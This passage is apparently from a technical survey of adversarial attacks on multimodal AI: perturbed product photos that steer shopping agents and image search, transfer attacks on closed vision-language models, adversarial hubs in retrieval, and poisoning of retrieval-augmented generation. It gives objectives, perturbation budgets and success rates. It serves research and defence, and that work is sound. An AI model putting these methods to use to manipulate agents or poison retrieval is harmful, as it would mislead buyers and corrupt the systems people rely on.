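More recent work still treats this kind of promotion as a threat. *Band Together* (2026) covers sellers who alter both photos and descriptions. It demonstrates the attack on one of the recommenders that Cohen and colleagues attacked, but it uses gradients, so its results don't update the black-box figures.

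### Amazon's Titan, and starting from a surrogate

Some companies sell direct access to an encoder. A customer sends an image and gets back its embedding, from which they can calculate cosine similarities to many decimal places. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, attacked one such encoder, Amazon's Titan. They gave each of 50 photos a random wrong label, then used random search with a perturbation budget of 16/255 to bring the photo's embedding closer to that label than to any other.

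Queries alone succeeded for 30% of the photos. Zhang and colleagues then tried a hybrid attack, which starts the search from a photo already optimized on public encoders. Only 3% of those photos fooled Titan before the search, but the success rate after it rose to 42%. A photo optimized on surrogate models can therefore be a useful starting point even if it fails on the victim. With only 50 photos, however, chance could account for much of the gap between 30% and 42%.

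| Attack on Titan | Success | Average queries | Reported cost per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries alone | 30% | 20,919 | $125.51 |
| Hybrid | 42% | 18,019 | $108.11 |

The reported costs are probably too low. Each photo had a limit of 100,000 queries, so if the 70% of searches that failed had all reached it, the average would have been at least 70,000. The reported averages therefore seem to cover only the successful searches, unless the researchers stopped the failed ones early. At $0.00006 per query, a search that reaches the limit costs $6. Including the failures at that price brings the cost per 100 images to about $460 for the query-only attack and $390 for the hybrid attack, which is still cheap for a seller with a valuable listing.

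Success in the Titan test does not guarantee a high rank in a product search, though, because the test compared labels for one photo, while a search compares photos for one query. The altered photos had an average cosine similarity of 0.40 to 0.42 with their false labels, while genuine photos averaged 0.47 with their true ones, so an altered photo could pass as a watch and still rank below most real watches. A longer attack might close that gap. On ImageBind, an open encoder, using all 100,000 of the attack's queries raised the average to 0.37, well above the 0.29 of genuine pairs. A watch seller also has an easier start, because the photo already shows a watch.

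*Visual Inception* (Qian, 2026) compares attacks on one simulated shopping agent under several kinds of feedback. The agent stores users' photos and retrieves them by CLIP similarity when it plans a purchase, and the attacker plants a photo to steer the plan. An attacker who saw exact similarity scores succeeded 58% of the time after 1,000 queries and 65% after 5,000. An attacker who learned only whether the agent had retrieved the photo succeeded 42% of the time after 1,000 queries and 52% after 10,000, which is still below the 58% reached with exact scores and a tenth as many queries.

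An attack computed on public encoders, without queries, did better than any of these, at 71%. It took two minutes, compared with more than three and a half hours for the 5,000-query search. But the public encoders in Qian's main experiments include the same CLIP model that the agent's memory uses, so the comparison may favour the query-free attack. On Titan, whose architecture was unknown outside Amazon, almost nothing transferred directly. Queries help most when the attacker has no public model that resembles the victim model.

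### Searching over visible edits

Newer attacks often search over edits that a person can see. *VisualJevBench* (Zeng, Zeng et al., 2026) tests this approach on Jev, a model that returns a structured decision, such as a probability for each option, instead of free text. The search adds misleading text, arrows or highlighted objects to an image, or rotates and distorts it. It adjusts settings such as text size or rotation angle, keeps the versions that most reduce Jev's confidence in the right answer, and combines them into new ones.

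The search turned 51% of correct decisions into wrong ones, with an average of 7.2 queries per image. Without feedback from Jev's outputs, the rate fell to 39% and the average rose to 13.6 queries. Fixed edits with no search reached about 36%, so most of the effect came from the edits themselves. The search needs few queries because it chooses only a few settings rather than thousands of pixel values.

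This shows that feedback from a modern decision model helps an attacker, but it is weak evidence about ranking. Each test has one image and a question with a known answer, and nearly any wrong answer counts as a success. No other items compete for selection. In this respect the task is closer to QAIR's than to the seller's. Jev also returns probabilities, which a shopping agent normally doesn't show to sellers.

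The photo-editing experiments by Cherep and colleagues come closer to selection, since a VLM chooses between competing pictures. Their search also gets around the flat signal in two ways. The written feedback describes a photo's weaknesses and what would have changed the choice, which is far more informative than the choice alone. The instructions also call for large, varied edits. A new background can change a choice when shifting each pixel by one unit would not.

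For lists of text items, *GEO-Bench* (2026) defines a black-box attacker as someone who can submit lists to the ranker and read the ranks it returns. A seller can do this if the ranker is a commercial model with a public interface. On a marketplace, the seller controls only one listing on the page.

### Practical limits

Rate limits can be a bigger obstacle than the price of queries, which is rarely the main one. When Zhou and colleagues tested the image search of JD, a Chinese retailer, each free account could make 500 queries a day. That was enough for their attack, which needed 200 in one demonstration. At 500 queries a day, the average successful search on Titan would take about six weeks.

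Sellers also have to wait for the marketplace to update its index before a new catalogue photo affects results, whereas a search photo gets its embedding at once. If the index were updated once a day, the 640 uploads in the attack by Cohen and colleagues would take 21 months on a single listing. With 32 duplicate listings, the seller could test all the versions for one step at once and finish in 20 days, but the marketplace might notice the duplicates.

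An attacker needs many more trials when the system's outputs are random. Detecting a 5-point rise in selection rate takes about 550 trials per photo, as calculated earlier, so testing 32 photos in each of 20 steps would take about 350,000 observed choices. Small random perturbations would probably change the selection rate by much less than 5 points, and halving the difference roughly quadruples the trials needed. Zeng and colleagues handled randomness by counting a success only if Jev gave a wrong answer at least twice in up to three tries. That works for an attack that usually succeeds, but not for one that raises a selection rate by a few points.

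Competing listings also change during an attack. In a similarity search, a rival's new photo doesn't affect the cosine score of the seller's own photo, so a seller who sees scores can ignore it. A seller who sees only ranks can't tell whether the listing moved because of the latest edit or because a rival sold out. To find out, the seller has to keep restoring the original photo and measuring its rank again, which takes more trials. If a VLM reads the whole page, a change in any listing can alter its choice, so an edit that worked earlier may fail once the competing listings change.

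## Attacks computed on public encoders

A seller who can't test thousands of photos on the marketplace can compute the attack on their own machine. The seller downloads several public CLIP encoders, alters the watch photo until every one of them places it near a chosen concept, and uploads it once, hoping that the marketplace's hidden model will place it there too. This is a transfer attack, and the public encoders are its surrogates. The seller computes the attack without querying the marketplace, so rate limits and slow index updates no longer matter, but the seller also gets no feedback on whether the photo works.

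### The objective

Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, use four CLIP models and two short texts. The first text, z, describes what the attacker wants a model to see. The second, z⁻, describes what it should stop seeing. To make a black phone pass as white, for example, z is "a white cellphone" and z⁻ is "a black cellphone". The attack then looks for the change δ to the photo x that maximises

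Σᵢ [cos(Eᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(z)) − cos(Eᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(z⁻))],

within a perturbation budget of 16/256. Eᵢ and Tᵢ are the image encoder and text encoder of the i-th CLIP model. The first cosine rewards a photo that resembles the wanted text, and the second penalises one that still resembles the unwanted text. Each CLIP model compares the photo and the texts in its own embedding space and adds only a number to the sum, so the models don't need to have compatible embeddings.

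If all embeddings have length one, the part in square brackets equals a · (t − t⁻), where a is the photo's embedding and t and t⁻ are those of the two texts. Anything the texts have in common cancels out. Both mention a phone, so making the photo look more like a phone in general doesn't increase this value unless it also moves a in the direction that separates white phones from black ones.

To test the parts of the objective, Wu and colleagues counted how often GPT-4V, a model from 2023, gave an altered image a caption equivalent to the wanted text. It did so for 71% of images with the full objective. The rate fell to 46% when they removed the unwanted text from the objective, and to between 9% and 31% when they used only one of the four encoders.

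Many newer attacks aim at a target picture instead of a text. They raise the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the altered photo and the target, and some also compare smaller pieces of the two images. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that sorts the patches of each image into ten groups. It then matches similar groups and makes the paired groups more similar, with less weight on groups that have no good match. The attack succeeds if a model's description of the altered photo fits the target picture. In a test on six commercial models, leaving out this local matching lowered the success rate from 86% to 69%.

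### Why the details of the optimization matter

An attack can overfit its surrogates, much as a model can overfit its training data. Suppose one change to the watch photo raises the bracketed difference by 0.10 on encoder A but lowers it by 0.02 on encoder B, while another raises it by 0.05 on both. A seller who has only encoder A would choose the first change, which probably exploits a quirk of that encoder. A seller who sums the difference over both encoders would choose the second, which is more likely to work on a third model.

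In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) used three CLIP encoders to compute an attack called FRA-Attack. It succeeded on 44.5% of images against GPT-5.4 and 76.8% against Claude Opus 4.6. With a single encoder, the rates fell to 6% and 23%.

Random crops reduce another kind of overfitting, in which the perturbation depends on exactly how the pixels line up with a surrogate's patches. At each step, the attack cuts out a random part of the photo, resizes it and computes the gradient on that, so the perturbation has to work at many positions and scales.

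Resolution matters because fine detail gives the optimizer more ways to exploit a particular encoder. Wu and colleagues found that computing the perturbation at 180 pixels worked better than at higher resolutions, which they attribute to the smaller search space. The resolution at which GPT-4V later saw the image made little difference, so a seller's attack could still work after a marketplace resizes the photo. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead lower the resolution of the target image. Their attack uses a 56-pixel version of the target first, then 112 and finally 224, to match the overall content before fine detail can cause overfitting to the surrogates.

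FRA-Attack filters the gradient by splitting it into spatial frequencies and multiplying each by (1 − d)^1.5, where d runs from 0 for the coarsest pattern to 1 for the finest. In a pilot test on six models, this raised average success from 62.8% to 69.0%. Doubling the exponent to 3 lowered average success to 53.5%, worse than with no filter, so some of the finer detail does transfer. On Gemini 3 Flash, FRA-Attack did slightly better without the filter.

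Jia and colleagues got their largest gain from a simpler technique, averaging the gradients over five copies of the photo at every step. The copies range from a quarter to four times the photo's brightness, and each has a random colour cast. Without them, success on the six commercial models fell from 86% to 68%. Success peaked at 300 steps and was 1 to 3 points lower at 400 and 500, but the test used 100 image pairs, too few to be confident about differences that small.

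### How far more surrogates help

If four encoders are better than one, 64 might be better still. In the scaling study mentioned earlier for its perturbation budget, Liu and colleagues computed attacks on ensembles of 1 to 64 public image classifiers. They tested the results on classifiers outside the ensemble, such as Swin and ConvNeXt. The share of images that the victim assigned to the attacker's chosen class followed

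success rate = α log T + C,

where T is the number of surrogates, and α and C are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of the ensemble therefore adds the same number of percentage points. Going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps only as much as going from one to two, at 32 times the extra computation. The pattern must also break down at some point, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

Liu and colleagues also prove that if the surrogates were a random sample from all possible victims, the loss due to having only T of them would shrink in proportion to 1/T. They acknowledge that public classifiers, all trained on the ImageNet photo collection, are not a random sample. The logarithmic law therefore describes their measurements but doesn't follow from the theorem.

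The gradients of different surrogate models often push the same pixel in opposite directions, so their plain average shrinks towards zero as the ensemble grows, and the optimization stalls. The logarithmic pattern appeared only with methods that look for directions common to the surrogates.

For commercial VLMs, Liu and colleagues switched to 12 CLIP encoders. They counted an attack as successful if the victim's description mentioned the chosen object. The success rate on GPT-4o, averaged over five objects, was 47% with a budget of 8/255 and 86% with 16/255. Their abstract reports more than 90% for GPT-4o, but only three of the five objects exceeded 90% at the larger budget. The rate was 99% for cats and 52% for cars, so the choice of object can matter as much as the size of the ensemble.

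The 2026 attacks haven't followed Liu and colleagues' advice to add surrogates rather than refine algorithms. FRA-Attack uses three surrogates, and Jia and colleagues use five.

### Why would a hidden model agree?

One explanation is shared training data, since models trained on the same photos may respond to the same patterns. All the classifiers in the scaling study were trained on ImageNet. When Liu and colleagues tried the same altered images on three open VLMs, the attacks succeeded less often, as this explanation predicts, but VLMs also differ from classifiers in design and training method. None of these experiments isolates the effect of training data by training one architecture on separate collections of photos. Outsiders also don't know what data commercial models were trained on.

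Similar architecture is another candidate. Liu and colleagues report that victims with the same architecture share the same slope α, so enlarging the ensemble helps equally against each of them. But attacks also transfer between encoder families. FRA-Attack uses only CLIP surrogates, but it succeeded on 81% of images against Qwen3-VL-8B, whose encoder started from SigLIP 2 weights, and on 87% against GLM-4.6V. Yuan and colleagues didn't test any of the encoder-free models described earlier, such as Gemma 4 12B, which would be a harder test.

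Their result for an older model, Gemma 3 27B, looks like an exception at only 28%, and even that may be too high. Four weak attacks succeeded on 9% to 16% of images with this model, but on at most 2% with every other model. Some of the apparent successes on Gemma are therefore probably unrelated to the attack, and may come from how the model describes images or how the judge scores its descriptions.

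The third explanation is that different models come to rely on the same visual features, so a perturbation that adds a cat's features moves all their outputs towards "cat". In Liu and colleagues' pictures, the perturbations look more like the target object as the ensemble grows. We would not expect a recognisable object if the attack exploited only the quirks of its surrogates. The benefit of filtering out fine detail also suggests that models share only part of a gradient.

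Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, offer some evidence against this by showing that ten encoders attend to clearly different parts of a single image. However, an attention map shows which regions an encoder attends to, which isn't quite the same as what it extracts from them. Their own attack also depends on some agreement between models. It covers parts of a photo, records how a VLM's descriptions change, and concentrates the perturbation where the model is easiest to mislead. It reached up to 97% success when the victim model supplied the descriptions, and up to 93% when an unrelated open model did. These are best cases rather than averages, but a map of weak spots from another model was evidently still useful.

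The shared-features explanation fits most of this evidence best. It is compatible with the other two, similar data and similar architectures, because both are obvious reasons for two models to learn the same features.

### Closed models in 2026

In October 2026, Jia and colleagues published tests they had run that August on five commercial models. They paired 1,000 photos with 1,000 unrelated target pictures of everyday scenes and altered each photo within a budget of 16/255. The surrogates were three CLIP encoders, the image-only encoder DINOv2, and the small open VLM InternVL3-1B. The attack succeeded on an average of 66.7% of pairs across the five models.

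| Victim | Success of the new attack | Best of two earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 71.3% |

Under the earlier attacks, the GPT-5.6 models looked much more robust than Claude and Gemini. The new attack roughly doubled the success rate on the GPT-5.6 models but added only 7 to 10 points on the other two. A low success rate can therefore reflect a poorly suited attack rather than a robust model.

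To judge success, the researchers had the victim model describe both the altered photo and the target picture in at most 25 words. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of at least 0.5 counted as a success. GPT-4o's instructions defined 0.5 to 0.7 as the same subject from a different perspective or with details missing, and 0.3 to 0.5 as a related theme. In a successful attack, the victim therefore described roughly the target's subject when shown a photo of something else.

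More reasoning doesn't seem to protect the victim model. Yuan and colleagues tested three models with and without their "thinking" modes, and FRA-Attack's success rate changed by less than 3 points on each. They conclude that the attack corrupts what the model perceives before the reasoning starts.

Attacks succeed less often with a smaller budget. In a pilot test on three commercial models, FRA-Attack succeeded on 4% of images at 4/255, 28% at 8/255, 60% at 16/255 and 80% at 32/255. The headline results of both papers use 16/255, so a seller who kept to 8/255, a stricter budget that is also common, should expect a much lower success rate.

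### How the threshold defines success

Yuan and colleagues (May 2026) used the same kind of test and also reported what happens when the required similarity changes.

| Similarity required | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.4% | 94.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| 0.7 | 26.8% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.9 | 3.8% | 12.1% | 4.0% |

The columns cover the same images and answers and differ only in how they define success, yet the success rate against GPT-5.4 falls from three in four to almost zero. A threshold of 0.3 is too loose because it accepts descriptions that share only a related theme. Even the weak attacks pass it on 3% to 9% of images with GPT-5.4. A threshold of 0.9 requires nearly the same description, which two people might not produce from the same photo. The useful threshold for a seller depends on the goal, because making a watch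 register as "a watch" takes much less similarity than making it register as a particular model.

The problem also appears in measures other than GPT-4o's ratings. Yuan and colleagues also checked the descriptions of altered photos for up to three key nouns from the description of the target. With GPT-5.4, at least one of the nouns appeared in 73% of the descriptions, and all of them appeared in only 20%.

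The 66.7% from October and the 3.8% and 12.1% from May were measured under different conditions, so the gap between them does not show that attacks have improved enormously. The October figure uses a threshold of 0.5, while the May figures use 0.9. The two papers also attack different models, use different surrogates, and request descriptions of different lengths.

Two victims appear in both papers, which allows a rough comparison at 0.5. On GPT-5.4, Jia and colleagues' attack reached 67.2% and FRA-Attack 44.5%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 74.4% and 72.9%. Both teams also ran three older attacks on these models, and each attack's scores differed by only about 2 points between the papers, so the two tests are probably about equally hard. A fourth older attack, AdvDiffVLM, which generates its images with a diffusion model, scored 27.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the October paper but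 1.0% in the May one. Jia and colleagues exempted it from the pixel budget, while Yuan and colleagues report the same budget for every attack, which may explain much of the gap.

### Describing one image and choosing among several

In all these tests, a model receives one image at a time and has to identify what is in it. A shopping agent receives several listings, with text beside each photo, and has to pick one. Yuan and colleagues note that they designed FRA-Attack for natural photos, not for the text-heavy screenshots that many agents read.

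Most of the tests also replace the subject of the photo, which wouldn't help a seller, because an agent shopping for a watch won't choose one it takes for a fire hydrant. The seller needs the agent to still see a watch but judge it more suitable than the others, which is closer to turning a black phone white. That might be easier, since the agent's reading of the photo has to change less, but the 2026 results hardly test it. In Jia and colleagues' data, the successful pairs were slightly more alike to begin with than the failed ones, but the difference in average CLIP similarity (0.475 against 0.466) is too small to settle the question.

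Wu and colleagues also ran a small test, separate from their experiments with full web agents, that is closer to choosing among images. They placed four images on a blank page, altered the first, and asked a VLM to select the one that matched the attacker's false caption.

| Image size and page size, in pixels | Success with images only | Success with text describing the original image |
|---|---|---|
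| 128 and 2048 | 29% | 13% |
| 128 and 512 | 45% | 22% |
| 256 and 2048 | 40% | 33% |
| 256 and 512 | 55% | 38% |

Accurate text beside the image, which a listing's title normally provides, lowered the success rate in every case. The attack succeeded more often with larger images on a page of the same size, so a small thumbnail in a page of search results is a poor place for it. The test was easier than the seller's problem in that the request described exactly what the attacker had made the altered image resemble, and the other three pictures showed different items. On a page of watches, every competing photo already matches the request.

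## Making one image come up for many searches

Buyers describe what they want in many ways, so a watch seller would like one photo to rank high for "a watch for everyday use", "a gift for my father" and any other search that might lead to a sale. The attacks computed on public encoders mostly moved a photo towards one text or one picture. Against an explicit retriever, an attacker can instead try to turn the photo into a hub, an item whose embedding is close to those of many queries. The retriever then returns the photo for all of those queries, whether or not it fits them.

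### Why hubs occur naturally

Hubs exist without any attacker. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2009) counted how often each point in a data set appears among the k nearest neighbours of the others. As the number of dimensions grows, these counts become very uneven, and a few points, the hubs, appear among the nearest neighbours of many others.

*GICDM* (2026) explains this with Pythagoras' theorem. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the squared distance between points x and y is roughly

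‖x − y‖² ≈ ‖x‖² + ‖y‖²,

where ‖x‖ and ‖y‖ are their distances from the centre of the data. Suppose the space has 512 dimensions and a typical point has a squared distance of 512 from the centre. A point y at 450 is then about 962 from a typical x, while other points are about 1,024 from it. The same head start of 62 applies for nearly every x, so y tends to be a near neighbour of them all. Removing y doesn't help, because the next most central point takes its place.

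Natural hubs cause a noticeable share of search errors. *TowerBridge* (2026) tested 21 CLIP models and defined hubs as the roughly 5% of images that appeared most often in the top ten results. In the median model, 28% of text searches that missed the right image on MS COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photos, returned one of these hubs instead.

### Moving a photo to the centre

For a cosine score, "central" means close to the average direction of the queries. If an item's embedding a and the query embeddings q₁ to q_N all have length one, the item's average cosine with the queries is

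(1/N) Σᵢ a · qᵢ = a · c, where c = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ.

An attacker who wants the highest average score over all N queries therefore needs only one target, the centre c.

In a small example, three unrelated queries, for a watch, a bicycle and a lamp, have embeddings at right angles to each other. A fourth direction represents the general difference between photos and texts. The genuine watch photo is at (0.4, 0, 0, 0.92), and the genuine bicycle and lamp photos follow the same pattern. The attacker alters a photo until its embedding is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

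| Photo | Cosine with "watch" | Cosine with "bicycle" | Cosine with "lamp" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine watch | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Genuine bicycle | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Genuine lamp | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Altered photo | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The altered photo ranks first in all three searches, although it isn't a very good match for any of them. This is possible only because the genuine photos match their queries weakly. No embedding can have a cosine above 0.58 with all three queries, so the altered photo could not have ranked first in all three searches if each genuine photo had a cosine of 0.6 with its query.

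That ceiling falls as the attacker adds unrelated queries, to 0.1 for 100 queries at right angles. But real queries have much in common. If their average cosine with each other is ρ, the highest possible average score is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N),

which approaches √ρ for large N instead of falling to zero. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, measured an average cosine of 0.219 between captions in ImageBind, which gives a ceiling of about 0.47. The centre they actually computed had an average cosine of 0.454 with the captions. Genuine photos had an average of only 0.311 with their own captions, which leaves plenty of room for a hub.

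### One photo, 21,136 searches

Zhang and colleagues built their hubs from 100 randomly chosen captions. They averaged the captions' embeddings and ran 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent to move a photo's embedding closer to that average, within a perturbation budget of 16/255. They then added the photo to a collection of 5,000 COCO images and searched the collection with all 25,000 captions. The attack was white-box because it used ImageBind's weights. Its 100 captions also came from the same set as the test searches.

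The altered photo ranked first in 21,136 searches on average, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub. The altered photo's average cosine similarity with the captions was 0.392, so it matched a typical caption better than the caption's own photo did.

The effect on users depends on how many results the system passes on. The share of searches with a correct image in first place fell from 48.4% to 10.9%, but the share with one in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because a single inserted item can push the others down by one place at most. An agent that takes the first result would usually get the hub, while one that compares ten results would still receive a correct image about as often as before.

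Using more captions barely helped. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the hub still ranked first in 63% of searches. The choice of target mattered far more. When Zhang and colleagues aimed the hub at the most central real caption instead of the average of all 100, the share of searches in which it ranked first fell from 85% to 12%.

Hubs were much weaker when the query was a photo. On CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photos, the researchers used 5,724 images as queries to search 200 others. With an OpenCLIP encoder, an open version of CLIP, the altered photo came first in 4.1% of searches, only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub. It reached the top ten in 91% of searches, but ten images are 5% of the 200 searched.

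The likely reason is the modality gap, the tendency of CLIP-type encoders to place images and texts in separate regions of the embedding space. In ImageBind, the average cosine similarity is 0.292 between two photos and 0.014 between a photo and an unrelated text. In a text search, the genuine photos are therefore all rather far from the query. In a photo search, the genuine matches are much closer, so the hub must be closer to the query to outrank them.

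### Hubs for one subject

A watch seller gains little from appearing in searches for bicycles. Zhang and colleagues also built hubs for a single subject by averaging only the captions that contained a certain word, or only those in one cluster of similar captions. The hubs built from a word ranked first in 29% of the searches they targeted and 0.2% of all searches. The hubs built from a cluster ranked first in every targeted search and 8.6% of all searches.

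The 100% overstates the attack's strength, because the attacker had computed the centre from the same captions used in the test. A fairer test used captions from other collections to build the hubs and COCO captions to search for them. Cluster hubs then ranked first in 72% to 97% of the targeted searches, depending on where the attacker's captions came from. General hubs dropped much further, ranking first in only 5% to 36% of searches. A seller who doesn't know buyers' exact words would do better to target searches about one subject.

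COCO is still an easier place to win than a marketplace, where thousands of competing photos may fit the same search.

### Hubs without the victim's weights

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of building general hubs for a hidden model. In the transfer attack, they used three of their four encoders as surrogates and the fourth as the victim. In the query-based attack, they sent up to 100,000 requests to the victim's encoder and kept changes that brought the photo closer to the centre. The table shows how often the hub came first in text searches on COCO.

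| Victim encoder | With the victim's weights | Transfer from the other three | With 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 84.4% | 76.2% | 0.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 97.6% | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The two high transfer rates come from closely related models. ImageBind keeps the core image encoder of OpenCLIP-ViT, and whenever one was the victim, the other was among the surrogates. Transfer almost disappeared when no surrogate was closely related to the victim. The two high-transfer cases therefore resemble grey-box attacks more than attacks on an unknown system, although Zhang and colleagues reasonably point out that many real systems use one of a few public encoders.

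Their test on a demonstration image search by Pinecone, a vector database company, is a better guide to black-box conditions. The search used a variant of CLIP that the attacker couldn't access, and the surrogate was a public OpenCLIP model. The hub came first in 7.5% of photo searches among the 200 bird images and reached the top five in 32%, compared with 0.5% and 2.5% for an average image. The attack worked, but far less often than the COCO result suggests.

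### When the system answers from what it finds

Many agents retrieve images in order to answer a question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever finds relevant items in a collection, and a VLM reads them and writes the answer. Adding a malicious item to the collection is called poisoning. To change the answer, the item has to meet two conditions:

- **Retrieval:** the retriever must return it for the question.
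- **Generation:** once the VLM has read it, the VLM must give the attacker's answer.

As with a listing that must first reach the page, the end-to-end success rate is the rate at which the retriever returns the item multiplied by the rate at which the VLM gives the attacker's answer once the item is retrieved.

Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, tried to meet both conditions with a single altered page in a collection of document screenshots. Their attack minimises

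L = λ_R L_R + λ_G L_G.

The retrieval loss L_R falls as the page's embedding gets closer to the target question and further from other questions. The generation loss L_G falls as the VLM becomes more likely to write the false answer. The weights λ_R = 2 and λ_G = 1 set how much each loss counts.

Changing a pixel can lower one loss while raising the other. Suppose brightening a pixel lowers L_R by 0.002 and raises L_G by 0.003, but the weighted total still falls by 0.001. The attack then brightens the pixel, which helps the retriever find the page but makes the false answer less likely. With a budget of 8/255, the attack can't easily offset this by changing other pixels.

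With an older CLIP retriever, the altered page always came first among 1,000 pages for its target question, and the VLMs' answers had a similarity of 0.89 to 1.00 with the false answer, where 1.00 is a word-for-word match. With ColPali, a newer retriever made for documents, the page came first in 40% to 60% of runs, and the similarity fell to between 0.55 and 0.80. Shereen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of making one page both get retrieved and produce the false answer.

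Those similarity scores can make attacks look more successful than they were. True and false answers to the same question share many words, so even attacks that failed completely scored about 0.46. The researchers also forced the altered page into the VLM's input when they measured similarity, so the scores don't measure whether the retriever would have found the page. In a separate test with GME (another newer retriever) and the small model SmolVLM, similarity was 1.00 when the researchers forced the page in and 0.56 when the retriever had to find it.

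The same conflict appeared when Shereen and colleagues asked commercial models to make a page with visible text, without using gradients. With the CLIP retriever, every page from Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first, but the answers' similarity was only 0.41 to 0.53, about the level of a failed attack. GPT-5's pages ranked first in 40% of runs and produced similarities of 0.64 to 0.87. Text that repeats the question helps retrieval, while text that states the false answer helps generation, and a page may be much better at one than the other.

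### Newer retrievers resist general poisoning

Shereen and colleagues also tried to make a document version of the general hub, a page that would come up for every question and make the VLM refuse to answer. When they had full access to the models, the page ranked first for 90% to 98% of new questions with CLIP as the retriever. It never ranked first with ColPali or GME.

ColPali's scoring method partly explains this. It keeps many embeddings for each page, matches each part of the question with the closest one, and adds up the similarity scores, so one central embedding isn't enough for a page to score well on every question. When the researchers replaced the closest match with an average, the page came first for 25% of questions. *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (2025) also found ColPali less susceptible than DSE, another screenshot retriever, and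 attributes this to ColPali's more complex matching.

GME also resisted the attack, although it uses ordinary cosine similarity. The modality gap may matter more here. CLIP showed a clear gap between questions and pages, whereas GME and ColPali showed very little. When genuine pages lie close to their questions, it is hard for a page in the centre to outrank them, as it is for a hub in a photo search.

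This makes the 21,136 searches a poor guide to newer systems, including the VLM-based encoders that some shops now use. But the evidence for resistance is weak, because the test had only about 20 new questions and the attack had to work on both the VLM and the retriever with half the pixel budget of the COCO hubs.

### Giving the two jobs to different parts

An attacker who controls both an image and its text can avoid much of the conflict. In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied a system in which the user asks about a photo and the retriever looks for similar image–text pairs. For each of 50 questions, they added five malicious pairs to a collection of 481,782. The image makes the pair likely to be retrieved, and the text gives the VLM a false answer.

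In the "dirty-label" version, the attacker copies the user's photo and question into each pair and adds a false description. The copies filled the top three places, and eight VLMs gave the attacker's answer 98% of the time on average. The attacker needs no access to any model but must know the exact photo and question, which is plausible for a well-known picture but much less so for a snapshot someone has just taken.

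The "clean-label" version uses a generated image that fits the false description, so the pair looks consistent to a moderator. The attacker then uses the retriever's weights to change the image's pixels, within a limit of 32/255, so that the pair's embedding moves closer to the question's. These pairs took 97% of the top three places, and the VLMs gave the attacker's answer 90% of the time. Without the pixel changes, the pairs took 31% of the top three places.

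The attack is easier with five insertions than with one. When Liu and colleagues removed duplicate images, only one dirty-label pair remained for each question, and the other two results in the top three were genuine. The attack's success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 98% to 54%.

Sometimes an attacker can change only the text. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, leave the image alone and replace its caption. Their method generates many false captions, discards those that fit the image poorly, and keeps the one closest to the question. The retriever scores each entry as

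α · cos(question, image) + (1 − α) · cos(question, caption),

so a caption matters only if α is below one. That may be why *MM-PoisonRAG* (2025) found that false captions alone had no effect in its systems.

Edemacu and Shokri report a success rate of up to 91%, but that figure comes from a SigLIP retriever that found the right image for only 15% of questions before the attack. With the three other retrievers on the same questions, success ranged from 37% to 53%. These figures aren't strict end-to-end rates because they count any answer that appears in the false caption as a success. In one case, success was 50% although the retriever had returned the caption for only 40% of questions.

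### Changing one detail that answers the question

*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) poisons the image without changing its text or using gradients. The attack starts from a genuine photo that answers a question and visibly changes the detail the answer depends on. For a question about how many toes a rooster has, the edit would only need to change the foot. The rest of the photo stays relevant, so the retriever can still find the edited image.

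Gemma 4 31B, a VLM, writes the editing instruction, an image model carries it out, and Gemma checks whether the edited image supports the false answer. A single attempt worked for 4,416 of 6,046 questions. The researchers chose 1,260 of these images, balanced by difficulty and type of edit, and added them to collections of up to 30,000 photos from COCO or Flickr30k. Each system passed only the top-ranked image to the VLM.

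Liang and colleagues tested two kinds of retriever. One compares the question with an automatically written caption of each image, and the other compares the question with each image's embedding.

| Collection of 30,000 photos | Retrieved, by caption | Retrieved, by image embedding | Attacker's answer, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 57.2–79.8% | 66.8–84.1% | 40.2–61.2% |
| Flickr30k | 67.0–88.0% | 70.9–87.7% | 47.1–65.4% |

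The end-to-end rates are lower because the VLM doesn't always accept the altered detail. When the researchers gave six VLMs the poisoned image directly, the models gave the attacker's answer 69.8% of the time on average. Multiplying the success rates of the two stages gives a figure close to the measured end-to-end rate. The best caption retriever returned the poisoned image 88.0% of the time, and 73.1% of the images misled Kimi K2.6, which gives 64.3%. The highest end-to-end rate measured for Kimi was 65.4%.

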